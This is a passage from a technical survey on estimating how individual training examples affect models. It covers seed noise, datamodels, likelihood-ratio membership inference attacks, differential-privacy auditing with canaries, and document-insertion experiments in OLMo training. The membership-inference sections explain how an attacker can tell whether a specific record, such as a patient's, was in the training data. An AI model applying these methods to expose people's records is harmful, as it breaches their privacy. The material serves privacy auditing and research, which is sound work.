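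Without the penalty, a formula fitted to all 300,000 networks predicted the results of new subsets less accurately than one fitted with a well-chosen penalty to only 10,000.

With the penalty, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins on new subsets, where each margin was averaged over 100 networks per subset. This correlation pools many test images, so it partly reflects that some images are easier than others, but Ilyas and colleagues also report a strong relationship within individual images. When they removed chosen groups of training images and retrained, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96. The smallest group had ten images, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate the coefficients are for single images.

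*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also uses lasso, but varies the size of the subsets. Lin and colleagues added images to CIFAR-10 that caused the network to misclassify a test image. Removing up to half of the training data at random did not change this error, which implies that any one image had close to zero effect when the network was trained on the full dataset. An example matters more when the subset contains fewer examples that could replace it. Lin and colleagues therefore include each example with a probability of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and average its effect over these settings.

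They prove that if only k of N examples have an effect, the number of models needed is proportional to k log N. Dataset size then matters little, since the natural logarithm of 50,000 is only about 11. But the formula leaves out a constant factor, and halving the error still takes about four times as many models.

Lin and colleagues call sparsity a strong assumption. It is plausible when a few corrupted examples cause an error, or when an unusual test input resembles only a few training examples. It is less plausible for an output such as average accuracy, where thousands of examples may each contribute a little. Lasso also shrinks coefficients towards zero, so an example with a coefficient of zero may still have an effect.

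### The size of a typical effect

Regression can remove the variation caused by the rest of the subset, but not the variation caused by the seed. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured both in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. They drew 300 or 400 random halves of each of three datasets and trained 20 or 40 models on each half. For each test input, they calculated the noise-to-signal ratio λ, the variance between seeds on the same subset (σ²) divided by the variance of the average output between subsets (σ_F²).

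The median λ was 3.43 for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for BERT fine-tuned on QNLI (a task that pairs questions with sentences), and 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 (a collection of Wikipedia articles). The seed therefore accounted for about 77% of the total variance on CIFAR-10 (3.43/4.43), but only 16% on QNLI. Regression that accounts for the other examples in the subset could remove at most the remaining 23% of the variance on CIFAR-10 and 84% on QNLI.

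These ratios are for very large changes to the data. Two random halves of CIFAR-10 differ in about 12,500 of their 25,000 images, yet the choice of half changed the margin less than the seed did.

A rough calculation can convert λ into the size of a typical single effect. It is only an illustration, because it assumes that the effects of different examples simply add up. If a random half of the data includes an example with effect τ half of the time, that example contributes τ²/4 to the variance between subsets. All N examples together contribute Nτ²/4, where τ is now the typical (root-mean-square) effect. Setting this equal to σ_F², which is σ²/λ, gives:

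τ = 2σ/√(λN)

For CIFAR-10, λN is 3.43 × 50,000, so a typical effect is σ/207. The formula for independent runs then gives 15.7 × 207², or about 670,000 runs per arm. The table shows the same calculation for all three datasets.

| Training | Examples (N) | λ | Typical effect | Runs per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3.43 | σ/207 | about 670,000 |
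| BERT, QNLI | 50,000 | 0.19 | σ/49 | about 37,000 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 4,656 | 0.39 | σ/21 | about 7,100 |

The WikiText-2 experiment used the same seeds for every subset, and Vary and colleagues removed the noise that all subsets shared. The last row therefore applies to same-seed pairs, and independent runs might require more. For CIFAR-10, pairing runs by seed would save little, because the disagreement rates in earlier experiments imply a pair correlation of at most 0.18.

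Several of the assumptions probably make the typical effect look too large. If examples interact, part of the variance between subsets comes from combinations of examples, so less of it comes from each example alone. The calculation also describes an example's effect when the rest of the training set is a random half of the data, and the full dataset contains more examples that can replace it. However, the calculation misses any effect that all examples share, because every subset has the same size.

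Effects are also unlikely to be equal. If only 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images affected a given margin, and all by the same amount, each effect would be ten times as large, at about σ/21. Detecting one of these effects would take about 6,700 runs per arm.

By the same numbers, a direct two-arm test of one typical CIFAR-10 image would take about 1.35 million runs. Training on random halves of the dataset would take about 1.74 million, because the rest of each subset adds noise, but the same models would test all 50,000 images with equal power. *Datamodels* used 300,000 networks, well short of this. Assuming similar noise, a typical effect would be only about 1.3 standard errors even if regression removed all the variation caused by the rest of the subset, so the test would detect it about a quarter of the time.

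### Correcting for seed noise

Vary and colleagues measured λ to improve a common test of methods that predict the effects of training data. In this test, researchers train models on many random subsets and calculate the correlation between the models' outputs and a method's predictions. Seed noise in the outputs lowers this correlation, so researchers usually average the outputs over several seeds per subset. With R seeds per subset, the expected correlation is the noise-free correlation divided by √(1 + λ/R). For the median CIFAR-10 image, even a perfect method would score about 0.48 with one seed per subset and 0.77 with five.

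The correction requires at least two seeds per subset. The researcher estimates σ² by averaging the subsets' between-seed variances. The variance of the subset averages is σ_F² + σ²/R, so subtracting σ²/R gives an estimate of σ_F², which the researcher uses to calculate the correlation. With two seeds per subset, Vary and colleagues could reproduce the usual five-seed score with the same accuracy and two to five times fewer training runs.

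This correction works for a correlation over hundreds of subsets because it depends only on the size of the noise, not its direction in each run. It can't correct the estimate for a single example, because that would require knowing the direction. If an example's estimated effect is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.05, we can't tell from the noise variance whether noise raised or lowered the estimate.

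The same kind of subtraction can still show whether the examples in a large group have effects. Suppose the estimates for 10,000 examples average zero and have a variance of 0.0030, and each has a standard error of 0.05, or a noise variance of 0.0025. The remaining 0.0005 is the variance of the true effects, so their typical size is about 0.022. The researcher would know that many examples have effects of roughly this size but could not identify most of them. The 0.022 figure is also less certain than it would be with 10,000 independent estimates, because all the estimates come from the same models.

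## Membership tests and privacy audits of single records

The comparisons so far start from a known difference in the training data and look for its effect on a model. Membership inference does the reverse. It starts from one finished model, called the target, and tries to determine whether a particular training example, usually called a record in privacy research, was in the training data. That information can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data also learns that the person has the disease.

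With enough training runs, a researcher can estimate a record's average effect as precisely as needed. But the target model comes from a single run with one seed, and training other models cannot average out the noise from that seed.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The standard membership test is the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which dates from 2022. The attacker trains many models, called shadow or reference models, on random halves of a pool of data that includes record x. About half of the models train on x (IN models) and the rest don't (OUT models), as in estimates of counterfactual memorization. LiRA uses the whole distribution of each group's outputs as well as its average.

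*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for a classifier. The attacker takes the probability p that each shadow model gives to the correct label of x and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)). This spreads out values close to 0 and 1, so the results roughly follow a normal curve. The attacker fits one normal curve to the values from the IN models and another to those from the OUT models, then calculates the same quantity for the target model. The likelihood ratio is the height of the IN curve at the target's value divided by the height of the OUT curve there. If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker declares x a member of the training data.

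The threshold sets the balance between false positives and false negatives. For a single record x, the false-positive rate is the share of models trained without x for which the test declares x a member. The true-positive rate, or power, is the same share among models trained with x.

Separate curves for each record matter because a low loss may be normal for an easy photograph but a strong sign of membership for a difficult one. On CIFAR-10, Jebreel and colleagues compared LiRA with a simpler attack that used the same threshold for every record. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 10.3% of members, while the simpler attack found 0.1%, no more than guessing. A version of LiRA that needs less computation found 3.3% by training only OUT models and checking whether the target's value would be unusually high for one of them.

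LiRA can detect a record even when its average effect is zero. In the invented example, training on photograph x left the average margin at 1.0 but raised the standard deviation from 0.2 to 1.6. A target model with a margin of 2.6 would be about eight standard deviations above the OUT average, which is strong evidence that it trained on x.

### Two overlapping curves

More often, the average effect is real but the IN and OUT distributions overlap too much to classify a single model. Suppose a record's OUT outputs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and its IN outputs have the same distribution shifted up by τ = 0.5σ. σ includes variation from the rest of each random subset as well as seed noise. With 10,000 models in each group, the standard error of the estimated effect is 0.014σ, so the effect is about 35 standard errors from zero.

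Suppose the target's output equals the IN average. The likelihood ratio is only 1.13, because the OUT curve is almost as high at that point. An attacker who initially put the probability of membership at 50% would raise it to 53%. Using more shadow models would give more precise estimates of the two curves but would not reduce their overlap.

The table shows how well the test works for different separations, assuming that the attacker knows both curves exactly.

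| Separation (τ/σ) | Correct decisions, threshold midway | Power at 5% false positives | Power at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 13% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 69% | 26% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 84% | 64% | 14% |
| 3 | 93% | 91% | 46% |

The reliability of a positive result also depends on the prior probability of membership. Suppose 1% of the records an attacker tests are in the training data. At a separation of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test detects 1.8% of members, but non-members outnumber members by 99 to 1, so only about 16% of the records it flags are members. If half the tested records were in the training data, the figure would be 95%.

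### Language models trained on millions of documents

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied LiRA to models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on a random half of a pool of web documents from C4 and used the loss on a document as the output. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, as a well-known scaling rule recommends, with a single pass over the documents.

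The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than chance. With 128 reference models, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 across seven model sizes, with no consistent trend. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2% for the model size tested, so more reference models would hardly have helped.

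Training on the same documents repeatedly made them much easier to detect. For a model with 140 million parameters trained on about 524,000 documents, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one epoch to 0.944 after three, and approached 1 after thirteen. In single-epoch training, documents that appeared late were easier to detect than early ones, and the most detectable documents tended to be longer and contain rarer words.

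To study individual documents, Hayes and colleagues trained 128 models, each on a random half of a pool of 16,777,216 documents. They used each model in turn as the target and the others as reference models, so about 64 targets had trained on any given document. For each of those targets, they calculated the probability that LiRA would correctly call the document a member, where a likelihood ratio of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The mean over all documents was 0.543.

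The probability for a single document varied between targets with an average standard deviation of 0.143, so it could easily fall above 0.5 for one target and below it for another. The final version of *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* describes many of the membership decisions as statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip.

These figures agree well with the two-curve model. If every document had two normal curves of equal width, a mean of 0.543 would imply a separation of about 0.6σ and a standard deviation of 0.14 between targets. At that separation, a test with a 5% false positive rate has a power of about 15%. However, the documents varied, and many had a mean above 0.6. The targets also differed in their other training documents, so the seed did not cause all of the variation.

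LiRA was more useful for finding groups of documents that included many members. Of the 1,000 documents with the highest scores for one model, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected by chance. The score was therefore informative about membership, but 287 of these top-scoring documents were not members.

### Flagged records that change from run to run

Auditors sometimes use LiRA to list vulnerable records that need extra protection. Jebreel and colleagues tested whether such a list stays the same when they repeated the whole procedure with new seeds. They trained 12 collections of 256 image classifiers on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set, with the same settings each time. Every image was in the training data of 128 models per collection. They counted an image as flagged if LiRA detected it in at least one of those models at a false-positive rate of 0.001%.

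On average, two collections together flagged 2,142 images, and both flagged 954 of them. All 12 collections together flagged 4,833 images, but only 367 (7.6%) were flagged by all 12. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that a record's vulnerability depends on randomness in training as well as on the record itself.

Lists like these would change even if every image had a fixed chance of detection. Suppose LiRA detects an image in 1% of the models trained on it. In a collection of 128 such models, the image has a 72% chance of being detected at least once, but it has only a 2% chance of being detected in all 12 collections. The changing lists therefore don't show how much the images' underlying vulnerability changes.

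Rankings were more stable. When Jebreel and colleagues ranked all 50,000 images by the gap between their typical IN and OUT scores, the rankings from two collections had an average correlation of 0.83. On average, 330 of the 500 highest-ranked images in one collection were also in the top 500 in another. About 90% of the images that dropped out of the top 500 remained in the top 6%. An auditor who wants to protect the most vulnerable records should therefore use a ranking and include more records than a strict threshold would select.

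The attacker's random seeds also affect which members an attack detects. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, built the same attack three times from the same data with different seeds, and the three versions detected noticeably different sets of members. They recommend combining several versions and several kinds of attack, since one may find a member that another misses. The combined test needs a new threshold, because three tests that each wrongly flag 5% of non-members could together flag up to 15%.

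Both the training recipe and the choice of threshold affect how reliable a positive result is. Stronger measures against overfitting reduced LiRA's power on CIFAR-10 from 10.3% to 2.7% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and starting from a pretrained model reduced it to 0.5%. Test accuracy rose in both cases. Jebreel and colleagues also chose thresholds from shadow models alone, as a real attacker would have to. When they aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% on the classifiers with stronger measures against overfitting, the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely between targets.

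Very low false-positive rates are especially hard to verify for a single record. With 64 OUT models, one false alarm is a rate of 1.6%. A claimed rate of 0.1% for that record therefore depends on the fitted normal curve being accurate far out in its tail, where there may be no observations. Pooling results over thousands of records gives more data, but a few records can have much higher rates even when the average is low.

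### Differential privacy as a limit on detection

The overlap between IN and OUT models protects many records in practice, but it guarantees nothing about an unusual record. Differential privacy provides such a guarantee. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible trained models:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

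A small ε means that adding or removing a record can change the probability of any outcome by only a small factor. δ is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed this limit.

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership tests. Let D contain record x and D′ be the same dataset without it, and let S be the set of all models for which a test would declare x a member. The probability of S without x is the test's false-positive rate, α, and the probability with x is its power. Therefore:

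power ≤ e^ε · α + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false-positive rate of α = 0.05, the power is at most 2.718 × 0.05, or about 0.14. Two normal curves separated by 0.55σ would give the same power at that rate. The limit applies to every test, including one that examines all the model's weights, and to every record, however unusual.

The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 2, the limit on power is 0.37. At ε = 3, this formula gives no useful limit, and applying the definition in the other direction, from D′ to D, still allows a power of up to 0.95. Replacing a record counts as two changes and doubles ε. A procedure with ε = 1 for adding or removing a record therefore allows a power of up to 0.37 when the test compares two alternative records.

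The usual method, called DP-SGD, limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise at every training step. This noise makes training slower and the model less accurate. Hyland and Tople's measurements suggest that variation between seeds in ordinary training may hide a typical record just as well, but this variation sets no limit that holds for all records.

A record's average effect can still be measurable under differential privacy, because the limit above applies to one trained model. If someone trains k models independently on the same data and releases them all, the simplest guarantee for the whole set is kε. With ten models and ε = 1 for each, the total is 10, which is too weak to rule out almost certain detection. A researcher who can retrain hundreds of times may therefore measure a small τ precisely, even though someone with only one of the models can barely tell whether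 the record was used.

### Audits with and without a canary

A proof of differential privacy may contain a mistake, and so may the code that implements the training procedure. To check, an auditor trains many models with a canary and many without it, then runs a membership test on each one. Rearranging the limit on power gives a minimum value for ε:

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ)/false-positive rate)

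Suppose the test detects the canary in 400 of 1,000 models trained with it and in 50 of 1,000 trained without it. With δ = 0, the estimate of ε is ln(0.40/0.05), or 2.1. To allow for chance, the auditor uses the lower end of the confidence interval for the first rate (0.37) and the upper end for the second (0.065), which gives about 1.7. If the developer had promised ε = 1, the audit would show with 95% confidence that the promise was false. A promise of ε = 4 would be consistent with the result but not proven by it, since a stronger test or a different canary might give a higher estimate.

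The number of models limits what an audit can show. Even if the test made no mistakes on 100 models with the canary and 100 without it, the auditor could only conclude that ε is at least 3.3. With 1,000 of each, a test that made no mistakes would show that ε is at least 5.6. The auditor also has to choose the test's threshold using separate models, because tuning it on the audited models would make the test look better than it is.

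Because the guarantee covers every record, the auditor can choose the canary that is easiest to detect. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, explain what makes a record detectable in linear regression, where they could work out the answer exactly. Let r be the error that the true relationship makes on the record, and let h measure how far the record's features lie from the average (the squared distance, adjusted for the spread of the data). For n training records and p fitted coefficients, training on the record lowers the expected loss on it by about:

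2r²h/(n − p)

The largest reductions therefore come from records that have unusual features and that the model would otherwise predict badly. A record with only one of these properties has less effect. A mislabelled photograph of an unusual object has both, which makes it a natural canary.

Detection also depends on how much the loss varies between models. Here the variation comes from the other training records, because linear regression has no seed. The formulas of Dorseuil and colleagues imply that the IN and OUT curves are separated by roughly (r/s)√(h/n), where s is the standard deviation of the noise in the data. With 10,000 records and 10 features, an ordinary record has r = s and h = 10. Its separation is about 0.03, which gives a test with 5% false positives a power of 5.3%. A canary with an error of 10s and features seven times as far from the average as usual has a separation of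 about 2, which gives the same test a power of about 70%.

If such a canary is easy to detect, the privacy guarantee may have a serious fault, but ordinary records in the same dataset may still be hard to detect. Failing to detect thousands of ordinary records doesn't show that the guarantee holds for the most exposed record.

### Many canaries in one run

Training thousands of models is impractical if each one is large. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) replaced the many runs with a single run that uses many canaries. The auditor prepares perhaps 1,000 canaries, tosses a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it, and trains one model on the resulting dataset. A membership test scores the canaries, and the auditor uses the scores to guess which ones were included. The auditor may guess only for the highest and lowest scores, since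 those in the middle are uncertain.

Differential privacy limits how often these guesses can be right. Before training, the odds that a given canary was included are 1 to 1. With δ = 0, seeing the trained model can multiply these odds by at most e^ε, even if the auditor knows the results of all the other coin tosses. The probability of a correct guess is therefore at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1. At that ε, an auditor who makes 100 guesses would get at most about 73 right on average. If 90 are right, ε is at least 1.6 with 95% confidence. A positive δ adds a small correction.

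One run is enough for a valid statement about ε because the separate coin tosses provide the randomness for the test, and the limit on each guess holds whatever happened to the other canaries. This is consistent with the rule that many measurements of one model count as only one observation, since that rule applies to estimates of how outputs vary between seeds, which the auditor isn't making.

An audit that trains only one model can't measure the effect of a single canary, because each canary is either in or out of that model and the auditor never sees the other outcome. A correct guess about canary 17 is weak evidence that the model memorized it, since a random guess would be right half the time. Averaging over all the canaries can show that included ones score higher than excluded ones, which is evidence about canaries of that kind. Estimating the effect of canary 17 alone requires several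 models trained with it and several trained without it.

The canaries can also interfere with each other. Suppose an audit uses 10,000 canaries, and including one shifts every other canary's score up or down by 0.02σ. The coin tosses then add as much variance to each score as the seed does (10,000 × 0.02²/4 = 1, in units of σ²), which reduces the separation between included and excluded canaries by about 30%. Using fewer canaries reduces this interference but leaves fewer guesses, and even 100 correct guesses out of 100 can show only that ε is at least 3.5.

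An audit with many runs can use the single most detectable canary every time, but a one-run audit needs hundreds of different canaries, and it is harder to guess whether the weaker ones were included. Dorseuil and colleagues offer a way to find suitable candidates with less computation. They apply their linear analysis to the last layer of a trained network, which gives each record a vulnerability score without any shadow models. In their experiments, this score identified the records most exposed to LiRA and similar attacks better than training loss or gradient size did. The auditor can use the score to select canaries, but still has to include them at random and train a model to measure the leakage.

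## Many insertions in one pair of language-model runs

Training a large language model under hundreds of seeds costs too much for almost any research group. But a single run uses millions of documents, so researchers can insert thousands of test documents into it and replicate over documents instead of seeds. They flip a coin for each candidate document to decide whether to include it in the training data. If the finished model predicts the inserted documents better than the omitted ones, by more than chance differences between the two groups could explain, then insertion had an average effect in that run.

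Each document had its own coin flip, so each counts as an observation, as in a one-run canary audit, but the result applies only to this run.

### Matched documents and coin flips

Banaei and colleagues used this design when they repeated the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, a 50-billion-token stage that follows 4 trillion tokens of earlier training. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, falls steadily to zero during this stage. The control was the Allen Institute for AI's own run. Both runs started from the same checkpoint and used the same seed and data order.

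The candidate documents were mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. The researchers grouped the documents from each source by length, sorted each group by how well the starting checkpoint predicted them, and paired neighbouring documents. A coin flip decided which document in each pair to insert and which to hold out. The 7,814 inserted documents, some repeated, made up 0.135% of the training tokens.

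The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared only once. For these pairs, the researchers searched the model's original training data and replaced any document that shared a passage of 40 or more words with the inserted document. Shorter overlaps and paraphrases may remain.

The gain of a document d is the difference between the two models' average log-likelihood per token:

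g(d) = L_treated(d) − L_control(d)

A positive gain means that the model trained with the insertions predicts the document better. The estimated effect is the average, over all pairs, of:

g(inserted document) − g(held-out partner)

For example, if an inserted paper gains 0.06 nats per token and its partner gains 0.04, the pair contributes 0.02. Subtracting the control model's result corrects for the document's difficulty, and subtracting the partner's gain removes changes that would have happened without inserting the document.

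The average effect was 0.0221 nats per token, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0212 to 0.0229. A single exposure therefore made each token of a document about 2.2% more probable on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. In a sign-flip permutation test, none of 100,000 random combinations of signs gave an average as large as the observed one.

### Documents that never entered training also changed

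Comparing the treated model with the control run alone would have been very misleading, because the treated model also improved on documents that neither model had trained on.

| Source | Tokens inserted from this source | Gain of documents never inserted | Within-pair effect of one insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 60.8 million | 0.0421 | 0.0232 |
| Wikipedia | about 5.6 million | 0.0107 | about 0.018 |
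| StackExchange | 0.8 million | 0.0066 | 0.0251 |

An arXiv paper left out of training still gained almost twice the effect of insertion. The inserted papers gained about 0.065 in total, so simply comparing the two models on those papers would have overestimated the effect of insertion almost threefold.

Banaei and colleagues call this spillover. The model probably learned general features of arXiv papers, such as their vocabulary and formatting, from the thousands of inserted papers. Differences in hardware and software could also have contributed, since the treated run used 16 GPUs, the control run used 256, and the two used different implementations of attention. However, the largest gain was in the source that supplied 90% of the inserted tokens, which suggests that the inserted data was the cause.

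The institute had also repeated mid-training in a third run, with another seed and on 64 GPUs. On documents that were in neither run, this model differed from the control by only 0.0001 nats per token on average, so changing the seed and the number of GPUs did not produce a general shift. Both of these runs used the institute's software settings, though, so comparing them can't rule out an effect of the software.

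Spillover is stronger between two versions of the same text. In one group of pairs, the researchers inserted arXiv papers converted from their LaTeX source, then tested the model on text extracted from PDFs of the same papers. The effect on the PDF text was 35% as large as the effect on the LaTeX text, with a wide confidence interval of 10% to 53%.

The comparison with partners failed for the same group of papers when the researchers originally tested the inserted papers as LaTeX text and their held-out partners as PDF text. The control model alone separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.84, although it had trained on neither, because the formats differed in difficulty. Banaei and colleagues therefore left this group out of their main results. An unsuitable comparison group can also cause false positives in a test of many documents at once. When they used StackExchange posts as the comparison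 group for sets of 13 arXiv papers that had never entered training, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

Other experiments suggest that spillover depends on the material and on the measured output. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language models, one with a large set of inserted texts and one without. The texts included questions from standard tests, and the researchers chose at random which questions to insert and how many times. A single copy raised accuracy on some tests, but accuracy on held-out questions from the same tests mostly did not improve, and on one test it fell. Accuracy could also miss small shifts like those Banaei and colleagues measured in the loss.

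Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten unrelated experiments inside one training run, on subjects from arithmetic to invented facts. Their main concern was that one experiment might change the result of another. To check in advance, they briefly trained an existing checkpoint on the data for each experiment separately, measuring the outcomes of all ten each time, and found no significant interference. Using the same method, they did find spillover between standard tests. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points.

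### A clear average and uncertain individuals

The average effect in the OLMo experiment is about 50 standard errors from zero, but a single document's gain poorly predicts whether it was in the training data. Comparing gains across all sources gave an AUC of 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of held-out documents, the test identified only 3.8% of the inserted ones.

Two normal curves of equal width with an AUC of 0.767 would give a detection rate of about 10%. The actual rate was lower partly because the test used one threshold for every source. Held-out arXiv papers had the highest gains, which raised the threshold above the gains of most inserted documents from other sources. With a separate threshold for each source and type of document, the test caught 16.5% of inserted documents overall, including 52% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers.

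Insertion had almost the same average effect on StackExchange posts and arXiv papers, so the difference in detection came mainly from how much the gains varied. For arXiv papers, random variation between tokens explained only 9% of the variance in the within-pair differences. The rest came from differences between whole documents, including uneven spillover. Testing more of each paper therefore raised the AUC only up to a point, from 0.587 with the first 16 tokens to 0.726 with the first 4,096. Adding the rest of the paper hardly changed it.

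A document's length also affects how reliable its gain is. When Banaei and colleagues divided each gain by an estimate of its token-level noise, the detection rate with a single threshold rose from 3.8% to 8.8%. Even so, most flagged documents would be false alarms in a realistic search. If 5% of the candidates were in the training data, only 17% of the original test's flags would be correct.

Averaging over documents works much better. Across pairs, the within-pair difference has a mean of 0.0221 and a standard deviation of 0.0309. Banaei and colleagues used a one-sided test at the 5% level, which has 80% power when the effect is 1.645 + 0.84 = 2.49 standard errors. The number of pairs required is therefore:

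n ≈ 2.49² × (0.0309/0.0221)² ≈ 12.1

This rounds up to 13 pairs. When the researchers repeatedly drew 13 pairs from their data, the test succeeded 81% of the time. A two-sided test would need about 16 pairs.

Such a test can show that a collection was in the training data if the researcher has comparable documents known to be absent from that data. A significant result would not identify which documents had a large effect.

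### The control needs the same data more than the same seed

Banaei and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other reference models to find out how much the same-seed control helped. The "standardized effect" in the table is the mean within-pair difference divided by its standard deviation.

| Reference model | Standardized effect | AUC | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training with the same seed | 0.71 | 0.767 | 13 |
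| Mid-training with a different seed | 0.68 | 0.745 | 14 |
| Checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.27 | 0.603 | 87 |

Changing the control's seed required only one extra pair of documents. On documents that neither run had trained on, the difference between the two control models had a standard deviation of 0.0075 nats per token. Each within-pair difference involves two documents, so the seed change adds a variance of 2 × 0.0075², or about 0.00011. This is about 12% of the variance with the same-seed control, which was 0.0309², or about 0.00095.

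The seed in this experiment controlled only the order of the data. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much a shared seed would help in runs that start from different random weights.

The checkpoint from before mid-training was a much worse reference because it had not seen the other 50 billion tokens. A document's gain over that checkpoint includes the effect of everything else the model learned during mid-training that helped predict the document, and this effect varies widely between documents. A researcher who can't reproduce the original seed can still have a good control, but it should be trained on nearly the same data.

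These figures also suggest that seed noise was not the main obstacle to measuring individual effects. If the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.0075, each run has a σ of about 0.0053, and a typical effect of 0.0221 is about 4σ. If seed noise for one document is similar to this average, a researcher could insert a single typical document and detect its effect on the model's loss on that document with about three runs per arm, without uneven spillover from thousands of other insertions. But studying one document this way would take six mid-training runs, and the document's effect on any other output would probably be much smaller.

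### Repeated exposure

Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers more than once. The detection rates below use a threshold with 1% false positives.

| Copies | Within-pair effect (nats per token) | Inserted papers detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |

The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies and reached 0.7258 at 32 copies. Its spread between papers grew more slowly, which made individual papers easier to detect. The detection rates for repeated papers are rough because each number of copies had only about 100 pairs, so the highest one or two gains among the held-out papers set the threshold.

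Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. Using only the model's loss on passages from little-known books, they could barely distinguish passages inserted once from those never inserted (an AUC of 0.54). The AUC rose to 0.73 for passages with 16 copies and to nearly 1 for those with 64. Passages with the same number of copies were generally harder to detect in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion.

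### Forgetting

Banaei and colleagues measured the inserted documents' effect at 24 checkpoints during training, and these measurements show that the OLMo model forgot a great deal. The forgetting isn't apparent from the final model alone, where documents inserted early in mid-training had about the same effect as those inserted late.

At the last checkpoint before a document appeared, the average within-pair difference was close to zero, as expected. It jumped after the document entered training, then faded. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 of 23,852 steps, the effect peaked at 0.0843, and 21% of the peak remained at the end of training. For those inserted after step 20,000, it peaked at 0.0217, and 82% remained. Multiplying each peak by the share that remained gives about 0.018 in both cases.

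The falling learning rate explains this coincidence. Early documents changed the model more than late ones because the updates were larger, but their effects had more time to fade before training ended. Another learning-rate schedule might not produce the same balance. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the true peaks were probably higher than measured and the shares that survived were probably lower.

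Wei and colleagues got a different result in their timing experiments. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and inserted the test material during only part of each run. Models trained on it only in the first quarter showed no sign of memorizing it by the end, while those trained on it only in the last quarter memorized more than models trained on it throughout. Speck and Shepard also found that the trace of a passage inserted early in pretraining became undetectable. Finding no effect in a finished model therefore doesn't show that the document never had one.

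Training after the insertion stage doesn't necessarily remove the effect. Banaei and colleagues put both OLMo models through the institute's full post-training recipe, which turns a base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The average effect fell from 0.0221 to 0.0155 after supervised fine-tuning, then recovered to 0.0196, or 89% of its original size.

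The effects on individual documents were less stable. The within-pair differences before and after post-training had a correlation of only 0.32, so the documents with the largest effects before post-training often did not have the largest effects after it. The AUC fell to 0.697. The standardized effect fell from 0.71 to 0.55, which raises the number of pairs needed for 80% power from 13 to about 21.

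### The limits of one treated run

Every inserted document in the OLMo experiment has one result from a model trained with it and one from a model trained without it. The difference between those results includes the document's own effect, but also spillover from the other insertions, seed noise and any effect of the different hardware and software. Comparing the document with its held-out partner removes these other influences only on average, because the same insertions may have affected the two documents' results differently in any one pair.

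The narrow confidence interval around 0.0221 also doesn't account for variation between treated runs. Banaei and colleagues had controls from two seeds but inserted documents under only one. If all the effects were 20% larger under another seed, researchers could not detect the difference by adding more pairs from the first run. Estimating τ for documents of this kind, averaged over seeds, requires more treated runs.

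Another limit is that all the documents entered training together. According to Bordt and Pawelczyk, this would not matter if the outcome of each experiment had the same distribution whichever other experiments were in the run. That is doubtful for individual papers, because the spillover between arXiv papers is large. The model might learn less from a paper inserted alongside thousands of others than from the same paper alone, because it already learns some of the same things from the others. The estimate of 0.0232 therefore applies to one more arXiv paper in this particular mixture.

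A second treated run with every coin flip reversed would help with some of these problems. Each document would be in exactly one of the two runs, and both runs could use the same hardware. Both would also contain about the same amount of text from each source, which would remove most of the general shift towards arXiv papers. The effects of the particular documents that differed between the runs would remain, and there would still be no average over seeds.

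### Estimates from the checkpoints of one run

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses a single training run of each model. It studies Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose developers published the order of the training data and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Because the data order is random, each group of training sequences can serve as a small experiment that begins when the model reaches it.

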